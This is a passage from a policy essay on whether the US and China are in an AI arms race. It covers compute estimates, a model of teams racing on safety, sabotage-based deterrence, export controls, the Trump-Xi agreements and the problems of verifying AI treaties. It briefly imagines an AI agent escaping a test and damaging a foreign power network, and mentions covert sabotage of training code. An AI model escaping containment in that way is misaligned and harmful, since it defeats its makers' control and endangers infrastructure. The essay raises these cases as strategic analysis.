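Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that China had remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity, so counting only data centres in China understates the computing power Chinese companies can use.

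A lead of 2.3 times and a lead of 25 times suggest very different contests. The think tank CEPA complains that with so many statistics available, "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". It also argues that companies innovate for profit and that the leading AI companies are not building weapons. This argument is a good reason not to count data centres as arms, although several of those companies now supply armed forces.

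The American export controls of October 2022 are closer to the behaviour of states in an arms race, because their purpose was to hold a rival back. Richardson's model can represent the controls but doesn't support a confident prediction of their effect, because they raise China's cost weight, which slows a race, and probably also its grievance, which speeds one up.

### Officials, Scharre and Horowitz

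American leaders already describe AI as a race with China, whether or not it meets Wallace's threshold. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance, who worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.," and Senator Ted Cruz, who advised the country to "outrace" China in innovation.

Their best argument is that if the first army to use AI well gains a large advantage, a government that waits for proof of an arms race could lose a war before it has any. A build-up shows up in budgets only after it has begun, much of China's spending is secret, and a mild spiral looks like a runaway one in its early years. China also has the factories to turn one good drone design into millions of drones. This is a strong argument for watching China closely and buying some systems early. It is a much weaker argument for Cruz's wish for light regulation or Hegseth's readiness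 to accept imperfect alignment, because fielding weapons that fail in combat doesn't put a country ahead.

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but thinks the competition is dangerous, partly because of speed. He quotes Robert Work asking what America should do if rivals gave decisions to machines that made them faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more to keep up, until they reached the battlefield "singularity" that some PLA writers expected. Similarly, automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt fighting between two armies.

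Biologists use "arms race" more loosely for this kind of escalation. Faster prey favour faster predators, which favour still faster prey. Scharre thinks this meaning fits a contest in speed better than Wallace's does, because both sides can change a great deal without either gaining on the other.

Another danger is that each side will test too little. Before a V-22 Osprey crashed in April 2000, killing 19 people, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic problem that caused the crash. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. No foreign rival had set that deadline, so armed forces can skip tests even without a race. A belief in a race would add to the pressure. Hegseth's strategy lists testing among the possible "blockers" to faster adoption, which suggests that Scharre was right to worry.

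Scharre, who argues that there is no arms race, works at CNAS, a think tank whose donors include arms manufacturers. Bias in their favour probably doesn't explain his view, since they would gain more from a race.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, argued in 2018 that AI is less like a weapon than like the combustion engine. Many countries could buy engines, but armies that reorganised around them gained far more than armies that only bought lorries. In earlier work on how military inventions spread, he looked at what each one costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flat deck, in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had learned to use carriers better.

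If Horowitz is right, counting models or chips won't show who is ahead. Exercises, promotions and training would reveal more, but most are hard to observe from outside. Scharre now holds a similar view, and told Rodriguez that the two countries are in an "adoption competition". The weakness of this position is that adoption can itself become an arms race. If each army rushes to reorganise because the other is doing so, the process meets every part of Wallace's definition except the growth in spending.

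### What scholars of China see

Many specialists on China think American officials misread Beijing's priorities. Transformer, an online publication about AI, collects their views. The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI across the economy, doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party takes a practical view of AI, based on what the technology can do for the Party's economic, political and social goals within about five years. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese developers are racing for "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration".

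Funding levels partly support this view. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would require, according to Transformer.

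But Chinese developers may pursue efficiency because they can't get enough chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that relying entirely on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is the main reason, their priorities could change once Huawei makes better chips. The plans are also mostly civilian, and a government that wants AI in its factories and hospitals can also want it in its missiles, as the PLA's writings show. The specialists' evidence is therefore stronger against a Chinese race to AGI than against a Chinese military build-up.

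### The charge that companies sold the race

Transformer mainly accuses American technology companies of promoting the race because it helped their business. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

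Companies have used the same story to argue against regulation. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". A campaign group funded by Meta made a similar argument in 2025 against states passing their own AI laws. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data.

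The companies disagree, however, about what the race requires. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cites the danger from China as a reason to restrict chip sales. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

The article is based on a forthcoming paper that its author co-wrote, so it summarises one team's case and is not an independent check on it. It discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also gave $30 million to OpenAI and funded two research groups that helped shape President Biden's AI policy. The article criticises several of these recipients, which makes it harder to dismiss as the funder's view. Epoch AI has also received grants from the foundation, so some of the people who measure the contest and some of those who question it share a funder.

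The story of an arms race can be true even if companies profit from it. The PLA published thousands of AI-related contract notices in 2023 and 2024, and its officers write openly about using AI to beat the United States. Companies are also unlikely to have invented the rivalry, because the Third Offset came before any of these warnings. Transformer accepts that some people who speak of a race have legitimate concerns.

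Transformer's case is more convincing on the policies that companies justify by citing the rivalry. Even if every claim about the PLA's drones were correct, that would not justify exempting a chatbot company in California from testing its models.

### Whether the story can make itself true

In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union. By September 1961 American analysts had estimated from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, fewer than the United States. Kennedy's administration nevertheless planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States. The mistaken belief in a gap was one cause of this buildup, and another was the Soviet climbdown over Cuba in 1962,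 which gave Moscow a strong reason to build more.

Richardson's model shows how a mistake can have such a large effect. States react to the arms they think their rival has, so a state that overestimates them buys more, and its purchases then seem to confirm the rival's fears. Suppose both sides have a reaction weight of 0.9 and would each settle at 100 if they judged the other's arms correctly. If each overestimates the other's arms by 5 per cent, the final level rises to about 182. If each overestimates by 25 per cent, the effective reaction weight is 0.9 × 1.25, or 1.125, which is above 1, so the arms grow without limit.

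There is little evidence that this is happening with AI. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is only one remark, but the idea of a race could plausibly spread this way, by weakening the people in each country who oppose one. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues more broadly that talk of an arms race shapes budgets, military planning and industrial policy.

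American budgets suggest that the term "arms race" has limits. Leading members of the administration and Congress talk about a race with China. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG in a year when such talk was widespread, but the House bill gave it $1 billion.

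## Decisive advantage, deterrence and agreed limits

A game of Go ends with a winner, but contests between states often just fade or change. The naval race before 1914 slowed when Germany began to spend more on its army, and the Cold War missile build-up continued under several successive leaders on each side. Some people expect a contest over AI to be different because they think one state could get so far ahead that nobody could resist it.

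The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state with this advantage can impose its will on all its rivals, which takes much more than being the strongest. The United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the Americans had only about 50 bombs and little wish to start another war. The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

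### The argument for racing

People who want their country to race for the most powerful AI usually rely on four claims:

1. AI much stronger than today's is near.
2. The first state to have it will pull further ahead.
3. That lead will turn into military dominance.
4. Rivals will be unable to catch up, or to attack before it is too late.

The conclusion depends on all four claims being true. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true when the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is about 6 per cent.

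Nobody can prove that much stronger AI is near, and the Chinese government mostly plans for what AI can do within about five years. But OpenAI and Anthropic have told the American government that their models' work on cryptography was going much faster than expected. Governments also regularly prepare for wars they consider unlikely, so the United States might hurry because of even a small chance that China will develop much stronger AI first. The same reasoning supports caution, since there may also be a small chance that a system built in a hurry will escape its makers' control.

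The idea that the leader will pull further ahead rests on AI doing AI research. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and each laboratory's research doubles in speed once its AI reaches a certain level. The American laboratory reaches that level in January and the Chinese one in July. In those six months, the American laboratory does work that would previously have taken twelve, so its lead now represents twice as much progress. If research keeps speeding up, the gap in ability keeps widening even though the Chinese laboratory stays six months behind.

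Followers can also copy, which is easier than inventing. DeepSeek caught up with much of the American work on reasoning models within months and published its own method. A leader can make copying harder by keeping its best models secret, but then it has to protect them from spies. Research also requires experiments, which need chips, so faster thinking alone might not double the speed of a laboratory's research.

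*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner of such a race could completely dominate the losers. China has about 600 nuclear warheads, according to outside estimates. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave six, enough to destroy several American cities. Supporters of racing can reply that a much stronger AI might find every submarine and mobile launcher, or break into the networks that carry the order to fire. But a president would have to trust the plan to work the first time, because nobody can rehearse it against the real Chinese forces. The gap between simulation and reality, which made a dogfighting program hard to judge, would put cities at risk in this case.

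The claim that rivals can't strike first is in tension with the other three. A Chinese leader who believed America was about to gain a permanent advantage would have a strong reason to attack first. The PLA professors Rong and Hu gave a similar warning in PLA Daily. The leading state could try to keep its project secret, but a large data centre is hard to hide. The state could also threaten to retaliate, but that threat is less likely to deter a rival that thinks it will lose everything by waiting.

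### Trading safety for speed

Racing may also make the AI itself more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

Score = capability − safety

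The winner's AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

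Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Team A's capability is 1.5 and team B's is 1.1. Their choices depend on what they know.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take every precaution, and Team A wins with a safe AI. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and a 10 per cent risk of disaster in those cases would lower its chance of a safe win by the same 5 points.

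If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice in this example is a safety level of half that capability. A weak team takes more risk because it would probably lose if it were careful. Team A chooses 0.75 and team B chooses 0.55. Team A still wins, but with a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, team A knows that team B is only 0.4 behind. At a safety level of 0.75, A would have a score of 0.75, and B could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.35. B prefers a 35 per cent chance of success to A winning. Team A therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, where B can't overtake it even by taking no precautions, and the chance of disaster is now 60 per cent.

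Team A could take every precaution if it were more than 1 ahead, so knowledge sometimes helps. This table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
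| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Knowing about a rival as well as oneself raises the danger in the first two rows but lowers it in the last, where both enmity and capability are low. Less enmity makes the race safer, while more teams usually make it more dangerous. When teams know nothing, enmity is 1 and capabilities go up to 2, having five teams raises the risk from 0 to 60 per cent.

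Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now release models that rivals can test within hours, though they hold back their strongest ones. The finding about knowledge doesn't mean governments should always withhold information from each other, because the teams in the model have no false beliefs for information to correct. Americans, by contrast, believed in the missile gap because they had overestimated Soviet forces, and better information corrected them.

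The numbers also depend on two large assumptions: that the first powerful AI settles the contest, and that caution always slows development. But a laboratory whose AI system keeps failing may find that making it reliable is also the fastest way to make it useful. The teams in the model also cannot sabotage each other, as real states can.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tried to gain dominance through AI would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the attempt, and that this prospect might deter it from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and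 Schmidt chaired the commission that urged the American forces to be "AI-ready".

The sabotage could begin with a rival's spies secretly altering the code that trains a model, so that the model turns out weak and nobody knows why. If that failed, the rival could use a cyberattack to shut down a data centre's cooling, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating such attacks. They say they are describing a balance that may soon exist because states already have the means and the motive. They also suggest ways to keep it stable, such as building data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

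In January 2025 Wang told President Trump in an advertisement that America must win the "AI war", and by March he was warning that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack. The two positions are compatible if winning means staying competitive, but the paper offers little support for seeking a monopoly.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on the question of when a state must act. During the Cold War, each side threatened to respond to an attack, and hundreds of incoming missiles would have been hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state has to act against unfinished work inside a rival's buildings. Suppose Chinese analysts see a new American data centre that uses a gigawatt of power. It might be training a model that could dominate the world, or it might be answering students' questions. China may be too late if it waits until it is sure, but acting early may start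 a war over a system that posed no such threat.

Sabotage is also only a temporary solution. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence might slow the most advanced AI projects for a while but is unlikely to stop progress permanently. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq built a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. Bombing an AI project might similarly destroy its chips but leave copies of the model and everything the researchers had learned.

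A state that expects sabotage will protect its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if this protection works against hackers and spies, rivals can threaten only a missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence could then cause the war it was supposed to prevent. The paper still does not reject deterrence, because it would slow both sides down, unlike a race, and might be worth its risks if there were substantial evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close.

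### Export controls

The United States has tried to hold its lead by a less violent method, denying China the best chips. How far behind this keeps China depends on how quickly researchers learn to do more with fewer chips. The estimates described earlier put American computing power at 2.3 to 25 times China's. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a sixth every year. If computing power were the only difference, China would then be between about six months and nearly two years behind. That lead would be decisive only if the United States could use it to do something irreversible before China caught up.

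The controls have had a large hole. They restricted the shipment of chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. In mid-November 2026 the American government issued an interim rule against this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as stopping buyers from getting around the existing restrictions through third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind.)

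*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies from countries such as China, Russia or Iran. Exporters also face more licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from South-East Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Identifying end users will help only if the name on the contract is the real user's, and a Chinese developer can rent through a company registered elsewhere.

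American policy still allows some chip sales to China. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that the best chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own chips, and he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right that China is that far behind, the controls are working for now. But the low orders also mean America is losing influence over what Chinese companies use, because threatening to withhold H200s has little effect on companies that buy few of them.

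Congress may tighten the rules further. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and some senators want Congress to review licences for advanced AI chips.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have also looked for limits they could both accept. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It also left open how far a leader could rely on software. A president with five minutes to respond to a software-generated warning might technically make the decision while relying entirely on the software.

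Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw promise, though uncertain, in the dialogue channels that came out of the May meeting. In September the governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

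In the two official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Americans announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese an "AI Dialogue", although the White House said that the leaders had settled on "super intelligence" as the term for the technology. The wording is otherwise almost identical, so this is probably a difference of taste, but it would matter in a treaty that applied only to superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far beyond human ability.

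The incident channel could help states avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and damages a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate, especially during a crisis over Taiwan. American officials could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and how to stop the agent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The channel would work only if officials believed what they heard, and a state that had launched a deliberate attack could also use it to claim an accident.

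Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two sides share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests are among the easier things to agree on, because each government can run them at home without revealing its models.

Bessent called the result of the Shenzhen meeting one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first limit would prohibit a drone like Russia's V2U, which apparently chooses its own targets, while the second might allow thousands of such drones as long as a general had ordered the attack. Bessent's third version, that neither side should launch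 a major military operation without a human being involved, would prohibit something that no army does.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Until they do, it is best understood as a more general version of the 2024 statement. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at a Miami summit of the Group of 20 large economies.

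### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Diplomats had been discussing the subject for 13 years. Experts have two years to write the text, but the conference did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) emphasises the progress made at the conference, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasises the lack of any firm commitment. Both descriptions are fair, since the conference gave the experts a task and a deadline but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc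 (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for blocking formal negotiations.

Most of the states wanted a binding agreement, according to AFP, but countries that have the technology were reluctant. They can block one because the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place, decide by consensus. In 1995 the members used the treaty to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army depended on them. Autonomous drones are harder to ban because Russia is probably already using them in Ukraine.

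States that want a ban could write their own treaty outside the convention. Canada and others did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and more than 160 countries joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make the weapons less respectable and harder to buy, but it would not bind the countries most likely to use them, and its members might leave if they felt threatened.

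The experts also have to decide what to prohibit. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. Under such rules, a ship's defence against missiles could remain legal, since it attacks objects in a small area for a short time. A drone that searches a town for soldiers would be banned because it targets people. A drone that searches for lorries would be harder to classify, because it targets a vehicle but may kill the people inside.

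### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

A treaty limits a state's forces only if other states can find out when it cheats, or if it has its own reasons to comply. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. A missile also takes months to build and, unlike software, cannot be copied instantly.

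A trained model is a file. If it has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, it fits on a one-terabyte drive the size of a matchbox. An inspector who watched a government delete it could not know whether another copy existed.

An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether it chooses its own targets, because that depends on its software. Few armies would let an inspector examine that software. The program that beat KataGo was trained against a copy of KataGo, and an inspector's copy of a targeting program would let an enemy train a program against it in the same way.

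Testing shows only how a system behaves in the situations tested. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 seemed cautious until he gave it a deadline. An army could also show inspectors one version of a system and use another in war. Records of human approval prove little, because an officer who presses a button every three seconds leaves the same record as one who thinks first.

Some proposals would limit computing power instead of weapons, because large data centres are much easier to find. But Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power at Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If a treaty allowed 100,000 at each site, nobody could tell from that estimate whether China was complying. Inspectors inside the building could count the chips, but the count would not reveal their use, since the same chips can train a targeting program and answer customers' questions on the same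 day. A limit would also do little about the image recognition in cheap drones, which runs on a computer costing about $100.

Inspections could also have the effect Armstrong and colleagues warn about, by showing each side how close its rival is. They would be safer if they also showed what precautions the rival was taking, so that each side could slow down without being fooled. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, along with shared discoveries and joint projects, because the dangerous choices in their model come from teams acting separately.

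The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons avoids most of these problems because each government has its own reason to respect it. A leader who lets a machine decide when to launch nuclear missiles risks losing control of his own forces, whatever his rival does. With drones, a commander has a reason to give up control, because when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, letting the drone choose a target may be the only way to hit anything. The wreckage may not show whether the pilot or the drone chose the target.
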